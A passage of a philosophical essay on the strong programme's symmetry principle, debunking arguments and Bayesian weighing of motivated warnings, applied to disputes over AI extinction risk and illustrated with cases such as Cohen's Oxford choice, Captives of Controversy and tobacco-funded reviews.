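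On the most ambitious reading, social causes are always the main influence on what scientists believe. Its defenders often argue that any body of evidence fits more than one theory, so something other than evidence must determine which one scientists choose. Okasha (2000), in *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data and the "Strong Programme"*, finds that two well-known replies to this argument fail, one of them Laudan's. He still rejects the argument, because it requires a strong version of its premise that nobody has shown to be true. Even where evidence leaves a choice open, habit or a private hunch might settle it, so a historian who attributes the choice to interests needs evidence for that in the particular case.

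### A discovery without a society

Peter Slezak, a philosopher at the University of New South Wales, argued in 1989 that computers had refuted the strong programme. His evidence was BACON, a series of programs that Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and their colleagues wrote to find laws in numerical data. In *Computerized Creativity*, Thagard lists Boyle's, Ohm's, Kepler's and Coulomb's laws among those such programs had "discovered". Slezak argued that if a program, which has no career, class or country, can get from data to a law, then social causes aren't necessary for scientific discovery.

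BACON's basic method is to calculate the ratio of two quantities when they rise together, and their product when one rises as the other falls. The program carries on until it finds a quantity that stays constant. In the example below, which uses modern figures, it looks for a relation between a planet's average distance from the Sun (D, where the Earth's is 1) and the time the planet takes to orbit (P, in years).

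| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

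The usual answer is that people had already done much of the work. They chose the problem and gave the program two columns of related numbers, with no irrelevant data. Kepler had no such table to begin with. He needed Tycho Brahe's decades of observations, and he had to accept Copernicus's view that the planets go round the Sun before a planet's distance from the Sun could seem the important quantity. Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* uses Kepler's third law and the sine law of refraction to test how well BACON's method describes historical discoveries. BACON's runs also involved no persuasion, while the strong programme is mainly about how a community comes to accept a claim.

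But this answer only partly supports the sociologists, because once the columns of data are given, the exponents that fit them don't depend on who paid for the data. Slezak's case therefore counts against the view that social causes determine the content of every scientific belief. It doesn't count against the symmetry principle, since Bloor said from the start that other kinds of cause operate too.

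In *Bloor's bluff* (1991), Slezak complained that Bloor excluded one of those other kinds of cause. He compared the strong programme to behaviourism, which explained behaviour by outside stimuli and avoided talk of inner mental states, and he noted that Bloor had endorsed the behaviourists' rejection of mental images. Bloor, however, told Briatte that he had studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and took his approach to perception and learning from there. If Slezak is right about mental images, Bloor was too quick to exclude a type of cause, but a sociologist can restore it for true and false beliefs alike without giving up symmetry.

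### Does the principle refute itself?

Critics have also argued that sociologists who explain all beliefs by social causes discredit their own beliefs. Bloor replied in 1976 that a belief can have social causes and still be true.

This answer works, though it leaves open which causes are good ones. The philosopher David Papineau helped to answer that question in 1988. As Kusch explains, Papineau held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give conscious reasons for it. On this view, scientists with political interests can still have justified beliefs. But Papineau added that science would not be reliable if only social factors produced its results, so sociologists can use his defence only if they accept that evidence also plays a part. Lewens thought that anyone who accepts this account of justification would have to give up parts of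 the strong programme. Kochan (2008), in *Realism, Reliabilism, and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that the account is compatible with the symmetry principle.

The charge is more serious against the relativism that Barnes and Bloor defended in 1982. The philosopher Paul Boghossian pressed it against relativists in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). If no standard is rational except in the sense of being accepted locally, then the case for the strong programme is also good only by local standards, and a critic with other standards can ignore it. A relativist can reply that she and her critics share enough standards to go on arguing. Perhaps they do, but she still has no argument that should persuade someone who doesn't share them.

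The milder relativism Bloor expressed in his interview with Briatte doesn't answer the objections to the 1982 claim about standards, but the symmetry principle doesn't depend on that claim.

### The version that survives

Under the defensible version of the principle, researchers should not use a belief's truth to explain why people accepted it, but they should allow evidence, argument and competence as causes on every side of a dispute, alongside money, training and friends.

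This version of the principle is weaker than the one Bloor and Barnes wanted. It doesn't require the same types of cause to explain both sides' beliefs (nobody has managed to define "same type"), and it makes no claim about which causes usually matter most. A historian can still conclude that one side reasoned badly, if she has looked at how both sides reasoned.

The symmetry principle still rules out a good deal. Suppose a sociologist interviews engineers who fear AI and engineers who don't. She can't attribute the first group's views to their social circle and the second group's to good sense just because she agrees with the second. She has to ask both groups who their friends are, what they have read and tested, and how well they understand the systems they work on. She may find that one group knows far more than the other, but she can't assume in advance which one.

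## When does the origin of a belief count as evidence against it?

The origin of a belief counts against it when its causes would probably have produced it even if the facts had been different. A critic who traces one engineer's fear of AI to his friends, or another's lack of fear to her employer, therefore also has to say how reliably friends and employers lead people to accurate beliefs.

### The debunking argument

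A debunking argument adds that claim. It concludes that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it does not respond to the truth. As Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, points out, philosophers have aimed such arguments at beliefs about colour, mathematics, morality, religion and much else. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the steps for any person S, belief p and cause X:

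- The causal premise is that X explains why S believes p.
- The epistemic premise is that X is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
- The conclusion is that S's belief in p is unjustified.

Tossing a coin to decide what to believe is plainly off track, but most off-track processes are less random. Kahane describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. Her way of forming opinions about him isn't truth-sensitive, because a truth-sensitive process would probably have led her to a different opinion if he had behaved differently.

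The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. His modest musical talent is therefore part of the full explanation of his belief, even though it has nothing to do with whether the theory is true. Kahane concludes that a debunker must show that the off-track cause kept anything that tracks the truth from influencing the belief.

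For a belief's cause to count against it, the cause also has to explain why the person still holds the belief. Kahane discusses a medical speculation that Karl Marx got his ideas about alienation from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the ideas, he may have looked for good reasons, found some, and gone on believing because of them. The debunker has to rule this out or show that the disease also distorted his search for reasons. Similarly, a student might go to her first meeting about AI risk for the free pizza and still believe in the risk ten years later because of what she has read since.

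Kahane complains that writers in parts of the humanities and social sciences skip all this. They start with a surprising guess about where a view came from, then treat the guess as established, and finally treat the view as discredited.

### Removing support and showing falsehood

Suppose a wall looks red to you, and then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. You have lost your reason for thinking the wall is red, but you haven't gained a reason for thinking it isn't, since red walls look red under red lamps too. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of information an undercutting defeater. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, it gives you reason to doubt the usual connection between your evidence and your conclusion. A rebutting defeater gives you reason to believe the conclusion is false, as you would have if you scratched the wall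 and found white plaster all the way through.

A successful debunking argument undercuts the justification for a belief. Kahane stresses that it can't show the belief is false or justify believing the opposite. A belief and its negation can both have causes that don't track the truth, so a debunker may succeed against both sides of a dispute.

Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, drew a related distinction, taken from Mannheim, between refuting an idea and unmasking it. A critic refutes an idea by showing that it is false, and unmasks it by exposing a function it serves regardless of whether it is true, such as keeping a group in power. People who see that function may stop taking the idea seriously. A critic who shows that companies use talk of extinction to make their products sound powerful has unmasked that talk. This could change how journalists report it, perhaps rightly,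 but the critic has not yet addressed whether AI is dangerous.

Calling an idea "socially constructed" often works the same way. According to Metapsychology's review of Hacking's *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking thought that people usually say this to undermine the belief that something was inevitable. Some only want to record its history, while others want to reform it. But an idea can be true even if it wasn't inevitable. Physicists might easily have missed X-rays for another twenty years, for example, but X-rays would still have existed.

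### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by their meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the world. Those who had studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine attacked the distinction, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. He found this disturbing, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

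*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. Such influences can't all count against the beliefs they affect, so philosophers have looked for a way to identify the ones that do.

Ronald Dworkin thought that Cohen had no reason to worry. If Cohen's arguments were good, learning how he came to accept them did not make them worse, and he could consider his education lucky. Vavova replies that this view would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own errors. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

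Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), argued that Cohen should worry because other clever people who know the arguments reject his conclusion. White then imagined that Harvard had no graduate students, but that Cohen had good reason to think any students there would have rejected the distinction. He granted that Cohen should still worry, but argued that the best explanations of the worry appeal to disagreement. Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed a whole population, nobody would disagree, but a citizen who found out would still have reason to doubt what she believed. Her example succeeds, so a debunking argument can apply to a belief that everyone shares.

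Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thought that whether Cohen has special reason to doubt himself depends on how Oxford influenced him. If both schools teach the same standards of reasoning, but students break them by going too easy on their own professors' arguments, Cohen is like a pilot at high altitude who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then realizes she may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen can impair her reasoning without her noticing, so she should lose confidence in her calculation, even if she happened to get it right. Elga argued that Cohen has no special reason to doubt himself if each school teaches different standards and its students apply them perfectly. Cohen may find it unsettling that a different school would have given him different standards, but Elga attributed this to the general sceptical worry that anyone's standards might be wrong.

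Elga's second verdict is hard to accept without limits. A cult could teach its recruits that the leader's word outweighs all other evidence, and the recruits could apply this standard perfectly. Under Elga's rule, a recruit who learns how he came by the standard has no reason to become less confident.

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) offers another way to limit the worry. If the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response, then learning that you would have responded differently elsewhere doesn't necessarily show that you responded badly here. But this helps only people who have kept to rational standards, and Vavova reports that Schoenfield thought Cohen had some reason to fear he hadn't.

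### Is there independent reason to expect error?

Vavova's own answer starts with an imagined experiment. You watch a video and then read data about pet therapy for elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters later tell you that half of the participants saw a version of the video with hidden cues, and that everyone who saw that version found the data compelling. They won't tell you which version you saw.

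You can't sensibly reply, "Pet therapy does work, and I believe that it does, so I must have been in the other half." That reply relies on the judgement that the letter gives you reason to doubt. The experimenter might have been primed too, but she can still say that she wasn't, because she has no evidence that she was, whereas you have evidence of a 50% chance that you were.

Vavova concludes from this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. To judge this independently, they must set aside the belief and the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter principle that people should revise a belief whenever they lack independent proof that they are reliable. Nobody can prove their reliability without relying on some of their beliefs, so the stricter principle would leave people with almost no beliefs.

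On Vavova's principle, Cohen probably should worry. Before he considered the distinction, he thought that Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers. Their students reached opposite conclusions, so one school had to be leading its students astray, and it could have been his. But suppose he had known that students tend to follow charismatic teachers, that Quine was very charismatic and that A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a bore. (Vavova made up these personalities.) He would then have had a reason, independent of his view of the distinction, to trust his own training more.

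Some philosophers think that "you only believe that because" can matter even without independent reason to expect error. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, considers a theist who learns that her faith is due to her religious upbringing, and argues that this kind of information can by itself reduce her justification. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence doesn't justify giving up a belief but does give the believer a reason to investigate further.

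Silva's theist may not be an exception, since she presumably also knows that religious upbringings give people faiths that contradict each other. This knowledge is an independent reason to expect error, and it is why the news about her upbringing is unwelcome. People who learned astronomy from teachers have no comparable reason to doubt it. Yarandi's point is also compatible with the claim, because a person can have good reason to check a belief before having enough reason to drop it. The claim is therefore roughly right, provided that "independent reason" includes ordinary background knowledge about how a type of influence tends to work.

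Vavova's principle has the awkward consequence that it never requires a person to revise a conviction on which all her other beliefs rest, because setting it aside leaves her nothing to judge it by. Vavova accepts this. The result may be fair to a member of a closed sect, who has no other beliefs to reason from, but an outsider has other beliefs and can still discount what the member says.

The outsider's task is also easier because someone who hears a warning from another person can assess it with the ordinary mathematics of evidence. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers a harder case, in which a pilot reads her gauges, becomes confident that she can reach Los Angeles, and then hears from ground control that she has been short of oxygen. It seems that she should go back to the 50% confidence she started with. But before take-off she would have said that, given what the gauges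 show, the state of her brain has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. If she updates those earlier probabilities in the standard way, she ends up ignoring ground control. Philosophers still disagree about how to handle this conflict, which doesn't arise when people learn that a thermometer or a friend is unreliable.

### How much a warning is worth

A report is evidence for a claim to the degree that the speaker would be more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' theorem puts this exactly:

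odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the report changes nothing.

Suppose 100 towns each lie below a dam, and 20 of the dams are unsafe. A resident who knows only this should give her own dam a 20% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4. Then somebody warns her. An inspector warns about 80% of unsafe dams and, by mistake, 20% of safe ones. A contractor who sells repairs warns 90% of towns, whether or not their dam is safe. These rates are invented to show the arithmetic. The table gives the average number of warnings from each kind of speaker, so some of the numbers are fractions.

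| Who gives the warning | Of 20 unsafe dams | Of 80 safe dams | Chance that the dam is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An inspector | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| A contractor | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| One or the other, equally likely beforehand | 17 | 44 | about 28% |
| Two inspectors working independently | 12.8 | 3.2 | 80% |
| An inspector and a second who copies the first | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| The dam owner's own engineer | 6 | 1.6 | about 79% |

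The inspector's likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds. The contractor's is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so his warning doesn't change the resident's odds.

If she can't tell which of them she is talking to, her answer is about 28%. This is below 35%, the midpoint between the two, because contractors give far more warnings than inspectors (90 per hundred towns against 32), so receiving one suggests that she met a contractor.

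Now suppose she took the speaker for an inspector and went up to 50%, then learned that he sells repairs and warns nearly everyone. She should go back to 20%, because the discovery cancels what his warning added but gives her no reason to think her dam is safer than average. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* generalizes this: people who learn that an instrument is no better than chance should return to the confidence they had before the reading, whether that was 80% or 40%. Learning that a motive explains a warning therefore moves the listener back towards her starting point, not towards zero.

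The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Suppose the resident thinks there is a 20% chance that the dam is unsafe. If it is cleared by an inspector who she believes clears 80% of safe dams and 20% of unsafe ones, her estimate should fall to about 6%. If she then learns that he works for the dam's owner and clears every dam he visits, her estimate should return to 20%.

A warning is evidence against danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger. A swindler who sells sham repairs might avoid dams that could really burst, in case somebody investigates. If he warned 40% of the towns with unsafe dams and 80% of the others, a resident who had put the chance of danger at 20% should lower it to about 11% after hearing his warning. A critic who infers from a speaker's motive that the danger is unreal needs evidence that the speaker's warnings follow a similar pattern.

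Many motives are only partly corrupting. A contractor who does look at the dam before speaking might warn 90% of the towns with unsafe dams and 45% of the others. His warning would raise the resident's estimate from 20% to 33%, a smaller increase than an inspector's warning would produce. Kahane divides processes into those that track the truth and those that don't, but the likelihood ratio also applies to processes that partly track it.

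The starting estimate also matters a lot. Someone who gives a danger a 1% chance will go up only to about 4% after a warning from an inspector, and will return to 1% on learning that he was really a contractor. People who thought a machine takeover very unlikely before hearing any warnings can therefore dismiss a warning from someone who stands to gain from it and still think a takeover very unlikely. But their low estimate then depends on the reasons they had at the start, and a critic who has written only about the warner's motives hasn't given any reasons for a low estimate.

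### More warners, and warnings that cost something

If two inspectors examine the dam separately, each report multiplies the resident's odds by 4, raising them from 1 to 4 (20%) to 4 to 1 (80%). If the second inspector just signs the first one's report, she should stay at the 50% she reached after the first report, however many others sign it after him. Similarly, someone who reposts a warning without checking it adds no evidence.

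Agreement can mislead even when people don't copy each other. Two inspectors who learned from the same faulty manual will tend to make the same mistakes, so their joint warning justifies between 50% and 80% confidence. Derek Parfit argued similarly, in a passage that Kahane quotes, that if evolution would have given us all an attitude whether or not it was justified, our agreement is no reason to think that it is justified.

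The owner's engineer in the table would risk his job by speaking. He warns about only 30% of unsafe dams, but he almost never warns about a safe one (2%), so his warning has a likelihood ratio of 15. It raises the resident's estimate that the dam is unsafe to about 79%, nearly as high as two independent inspectors would. His silence changes her estimate much less, lowering it only to about 15%, because he usually keeps quiet even when a dam is unsafe.

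This is why people point out what they lost by giving a warning, as Coxon did when he said he had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested. But the calculation depends heavily on the 2%. If the engineer also stood to gain from speaking, say by becoming famous or impressing his friends, he might warn about 10% of safe dams. The resident's estimate should then rise only to about 43%. To tell whether somebody is speaking against their interest, a listener has to consider everything the speaker might want, not only money.

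### Checking the argument

If the resident is an engineer, she can measure how much water is seeping through the dam. Once she has good measurements, it hardly matters that the man who first pointed at the crack was selling repairs. Her measurements screen off his motive, meaning they make it irrelevant: P(unsafe | measurements and warning) = P(unsafe | measurements). Kahane accepts the same general rule, that people assessing a claim should consider the reasons for it, not their opponent's biography.

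Screening off is rarely complete. The resident may have to take some of the measurements from the contractor, so his honesty matters again. She may also lack the training to tell whether a calculation is sound, or may judge it leniently because her friends accept it, as Elga's scholars did. She may also have to rely on judgement for some steps. Kahane argues that origins matter most when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. He is writing about moral beliefs, but a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet also contains steps that no one can check directly, and for those steps the origin of the forecaster's hunches matters.

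Even someone who can check every argument she hears cannot check the arguments that nobody made. If a man tosses a coin a hundred times and reports only forty of the heads, all his reports are true, but you can learn almost nothing from them about whether the coin is fair. Money and friendship can select arguments in the same way, even if nobody lies or reasons badly. They affect which questions people work on, which results they write up and which of those the public hears about.

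Selection can also affect who judges the arguments. Most philosophers accept Robert Nozick's argument against the view that pleasure is all that matters. He described a machine that would give you any pleasant experiences you liked, and expected that you would refuse to plug in for life. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's reply that many undergraduates aren't convinced, and that few of them get into graduate school. Their absence from the profession helps explain the consensus, so the consensus is weaker evidence than it appears. Nozick's argument may still be good, and readers can judge it for themselves.

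A reader who suspects selection can ask who had the means and motive to find arguments on the other side. If well-equipped opponents have searched hard and found little, that supports the claim, but a lack of counterarguments is much weaker evidence when nobody has funded a search for them.

### Tests for a social-origin argument

These questions apply to any argument from the social causes of a belief, whichever side it is aimed at.

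1. Is there evidence that this cause acted on these particular people, or does the critic only have a plausible story?
2. Does the cause explain why they believe the claim, or only why they say it or why others repeat it?
3. How likely would they have been to believe or say the same thing if it were false, compared with if it were true?
4. Have they since found reasons that would keep them believing it without the original cause?
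5. Did other people reach the same view independently, without this cause or against their own interests?
6. Can the reader check the arguments directly, and did anyone have good reason to look for arguments against them?
7. Would the same reasoning discredit the opposite belief, or the critic's own?
8. Does the critic conclude only that the claim has lost some support, or that it is false, and if it's the second, what is the evidence for that?

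## Can a symmetrical explanation be used to discredit one side?

A symmetrical explanation can't discredit one side of a dispute unless someone adds evidence that the causes at work on that side are worse guides to the truth. A critic who cites the strong programme against AI risk belief without such evidence contradicts herself:

1. She explains other people's belief in AI risk by social causes, such as their friends and funders, and her own doubt by the evidence.
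2. She treats this difference as a reason to think that they are mistaken and she isn't.
3. The symmetry principle requires her to explain both beliefs by the same types of cause.
4. So she can't appeal to the principle, or to the strong programme, to support her explanation.

Step 3 uses Bloor's wording. The weaker version of the principle allows evidence as a cause on every side. She could comply with it if she had studied both groups and found that only one had looked at the evidence. If she assumed this difference because she thinks she is right, she has violated the weaker version too.

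She may still be right about AI. She could also drop the strong programme and argue as Lakatos did, explaining the winning side's beliefs by its reasons and the losing side's by social causes, but she would first have to show that her side has won. The same applies to someone who fears AI and attributes other people's calm to their salaries.

Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, shows why giving a social explanation for only one side's belief can make that side look wrong. Many people in Northern Ireland believe that the bread and wine of the mass only represent the body and blood of Christ, while many in the South believe that they become them. A sociologist who explains both views by upbringing leaves open whether the bread changes. If she instead explains the Northern view by upbringing and the Southern view by saying that the bread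 really changes and Southerners can tell, her account implies that the Northerners are wrong. That conclusion follows only from her assumption that the bread changes, and the Northerners' upbringing is no evidence for it.

A critic who attributes fear of AI to a subculture and doubt about the danger to clear sight likewise assumes her conclusion, since nobody can simply see whether a machine that doesn't exist yet would escape human control. Collins goes further and holds that once people depend on interpretation, their upbringing supplies it on both sides. That seems hasty, because some people test their interpretations much harder than others do.

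### Staying neutral

The critic can escape the contradiction by explaining both beliefs socially and taking no position on which is true, but then she can't use those explanations to discredit either side. Even two hundred pages on how donors built the field of AI safety wouldn't support the conclusion that the danger is imaginary.

Her readers may also mistake her neutrality for a judgment that both sides are equally well supported. Nerlich (2021), in *Symmetry as false balance*, asked whether the principle overlaps with the journalistic fault of giving two sides equal weight when one has far more evidence. A reader replied under the post that it needn't, so long as sociologists don't deny that there are better and worse ways to interpret evidence. The reader is right, because declining to judge between two sides is different from judging them equal. But Nerlich also asked how sociologists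 could help people confused by conflicting claims about climate or vaccines decide whom to trust, and sociologists can't do that while staying neutral.

### Discrediting both sides

The critic could instead apply the debunking argument to both sides, saying that believers and doubters both have social causes for their views, so neither group is justified. This obeys the symmetry principle, but it also discredits everything else people believe. By the rule of reflexivity, that includes the critic's own sociology, so she has no grounds left for discrediting anybody.

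Bloor did not intend a causal explanation of a belief to discredit it, any more than explaining a heartbeat shows that something is wrong with the heart. In the opening chapter of *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, he compared the sociologist to a physiologist, who explains healthy bodies as well as sick ones, and to a student of mechanics, who explains why one bridge stands and another falls.

A more modest critic might say that both sides are guessing about AI and should be much less confident. She could well be right, but because evidence about future machines is scarce, which has little to do with anyone's friends or funders. Her argument also would not persuade people of the doubters' view, since someone who trusts neither side may still think there is a serious chance of catastrophe.

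### Comparing how reliable the causes are

A critic can use a symmetrical explanation to discredit one side only by arguing that causes of the same type lead people towards the truth in one setting and away from it in another.

One of Bloor's own examples fits this. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Sun by treating it as a hot body cooling down, and concluded that evolution hadn't had enough time. Geologists and biologists had no good answer. By the end of the century, geologists were telling him that he had probably made a mistake. Bloor attributes their new confidence to the growth of geology as a discipline, including its growing stock of fossil observations, rather than to any dramatic discovery. They were right, because the Sun runs on nuclear energy, which Kelvin didn't know about. Confidence in their discipline also helped geologists in the 1920s to wrongly dismiss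 continental drift, which Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, had proposed.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a way to judge social processes of this kind in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). He scores a practice by how far it moves people's confidence towards the truth, averaged over the situations in which they use it. If a claim is true and a practice raises somebody's confidence in it from 40% to 70%, the practice scores 0.3. If the claim is false, the same change scores −0.3.

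Two hypothetical journals each receive 100 claims, half of them true. Referees at the first journal accept 40 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones, while referees at the second accept 40 of each. A sociologist can explain belief in both journals' papers the same way, by saying that readers trust peer review, even though 80% of the claims published in the first journal are true and only 50% of those in the second are.

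Helen Longino's *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) sets out four conditions for how a community should handle criticism. The community should have recognized places for publishing criticism, and its members should change their views in response. They should share some public standards that critics can appeal to, and they should give people a hearing based on the quality of their arguments, whatever their power. A community could meet all these conditions and still be wrong, and Longino doesn't offer them as a guarantee of truth. But an observer can check them during a dispute, whereas Goldman's scores require knowing the answers.

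We can judge the geologists by whether they were right, because we now know about the Sun and the continents, but we can't yet judge today's AI researchers that way because the risk of extinction is still in dispute. A critic who assumes AI is safe, and marks down the training of people who fear it for that reason, is arguing in a circle. She could instead compare what each group forecast about language models five years ago with what happened, though a good record of forecasting next year's models may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. Or she could use Longino's conditions and ask whether people at AI safety organizations and university laboratories can publish criticism of their colleagues without losing their jobs.

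Under the symmetry principle, she would ask these questions about both groups, but she couldn't answer them from the principle alone. Lewens proposed that philosophers and sociologists work on such questions together.

### Three researchers who tried to be neutral

Even a sociologist who takes no side may find one side using her work. Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) described in *Captives of Controversy* how this happened to each of them at the University of Wollongong in Australia.

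Pam Scott studied a new animal health laboratory in Australia. In 1981 farmers learned that CSIRO, the national science agency, had permission to import live foot-and-mouth virus into the laboratory. The laboratory's supporters called the farmers irrational and politically motivated, but Scott showed that the supporters had political motives too. Farmers' groups circulated her papers and invited her to speak, while a supporter of the laboratory called one of her papers a "mischievous beat-up".

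The Nobel laureate Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that large doses of vitamin C could control cancer, but two trials at the Mayo Clinic failed to support them. Evelleen Richards compared how doctors evaluated vitamin C, a conventional cancer drug, and interferon, which was then at the height of its hype as a wonder drug. She sent her paper to both camps. Cameron replied that he might have written it himself. Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic admired the half that gave social explanations of the case for vitamin C, but called the other half, which treated orthodox cancer medicine the same way, a diatribe.

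Brian Martin, who studied the fluoridation of drinking water, had a similar experience. Opponents of fluoridation passed his papers around, and many supporters seem to have assumed he was an opponent as soon as they saw that he was explaining both sides.

Scott and colleagues concluded from these cases that a symmetrical analysis is "almost always more useful" to the side with less scientific credibility. This is probably because most people already thought the farmers had political motives, so Scott's readers learned little about them. But the findings about CSIRO were new and damaging, because its authority rested partly on seeming to have no such motives.

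"Almost always" is a strong claim to rest on three cases that the researchers reported themselves, and a fourth case in their paper seems to count against it. James Petersen and Gerald Markle said they had studied laetrile, another disputed cancer treatment, symmetrically, yet the American Cancer Society used their work to oppose the treatment. Scott and colleagues reply that Petersen and Markle separated facts from values too sharply to be fully symmetrical. That may be right, but if a study stops counting as symmetrical once the establishment finds it useful, no case could count against the claim. *In Praise of Futile Gestures* (Collins 1996) also describes a case study whose reception went against expectations.

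A side can have less scientific credibility without having less money or power. Ashmore (1996), in *Ending Up on the Wrong Side*, imagined a dying smoker who sues a tobacco company for printing no health warnings in the 1960s, when it should have known the facts. A symmetrical sociologist would call it naive to project later knowledge back onto the 1960s, which would help the company's defence. Martin (1998), in *Captivity and Commitment*, answered that this fits the rule that symmetrical analysis tends to help the side with less scientific credibility, since tobacco companies are rich but have little scientific authority. Martin had seen a real case while studying repetitive strain injury in Australia with Gabriele Bammer. They had hoped a symmetrical study would help injured workers, whose claims had the better scientific standing in the 1980s. They came to think employers who wanted to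 pay less compensation were more likely to use it.

### Does it matter who uses the study?

Collins (1991), in *Captives and victims*, agreed that people in a dispute will think a neutral analyst sides with the underdog, but denied that this makes neutrality pointless. Neutrality is a rule about how to do research, and a researcher can follow it while accepting that her results will help one side. Collins pointed out that sociologists who find more poverty than a government admits are called subversives, and that they would only weaken their own work by accepting the label.

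In their rejoinder, Martin, Richards and Scott objected that choosing a symmetrical method is not neutral if you know whom it will help. This doesn't show much, because a doctor running a fair drug trial may know that the result will probably hurt the manufacturer and still measure the drug's effect properly.

Their point about access is better. Martin sent a draft article to the 11 supporters and 6 opponents of fluoridation he had interviewed. Five opponents sent comments, but only two supporters replied, both to dissociate themselves from the article. Richards spent several months in Pauling's files, but at the National Cancer Institute she got an hour with a stand-in for the director. So a neutral method produced lopsided evidence, which is a problem with the research itself as well as its reception. But it isn't obvious which side the imbalance favours, because Richards noticed that it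 exposed the private motives of the vitamin C camp to close scrutiny while its opponents' motives stayed hidden. A researcher can report such gaps and try to fill them, so Collins is right that neutrality is worth attempting.

Martin later wrote that the three had made no major point about whether analysts should be neutral. That is hard to reconcile with the rejoinder, in which they said their aim was precisely to argue against neutrality as a rule of method.

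### Which side is weaker over AI?

Both sides of the AI dispute have rich companies among their supporters, so the side with less scientific authority can't be identified by its money. Which side has less authority also depends on the audience and the year.

The balance between the two sides among machine-learning researchers has shifted within about a decade. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and people who feared extinction had little standing in the field. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio had signed the statement on extinction. In the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. LeCun and many others are unconvinced, so neither side is now clearly weaker. A symmetrical study would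 probably have helped the worried side in 2015, but it is hard to predict which side one would help today.

Government attitudes have changed less steadily. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models in a declaration signed at Bletchley Park in England. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and by September 2026 President Trump was calling himself the "Hoax Buster". A president's scorn can affect which experts officials consult, even though it doesn't by itself lower anyone's scientific standing.

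Judging by what humanities scholars publish, doubt about extinction often has more authority in their departments than belief in it. A scholar there who gives social explanations only for belief in AI risk is explaining only the view her colleagues already reject, though she may feel that she is standing up to powerful companies. This is the "sociology of scientific error" that Scott and colleagues contrasted with the strong programme. If she also asked who funds and befriends the doubters, her colleagues might receive her work much as CSIRO received Scott's.

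## What did the tobacco controversy show about judging claims by who pays for them?

The tobacco controversy showed that knowing who paid for a claim can help a reader judge how far to trust someone's word, but not whether an argument is sound. The evidence is unusually good because the main American cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states in 1998 and had to release millions of internal documents, so researchers can read what the companies intended instead of guessing it from their interests.

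### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published a study in the medical journal JAMA of 106 review articles on whether breathing other people's tobacco smoke damages health. The reviews were published between 1980 and 1995. Reviews summarize existing research, often for doctors and officials who have no time to read it all. This table is based on figures from the BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998).

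| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Concluded "harmful" | Share concluding "not harmful" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Without such ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

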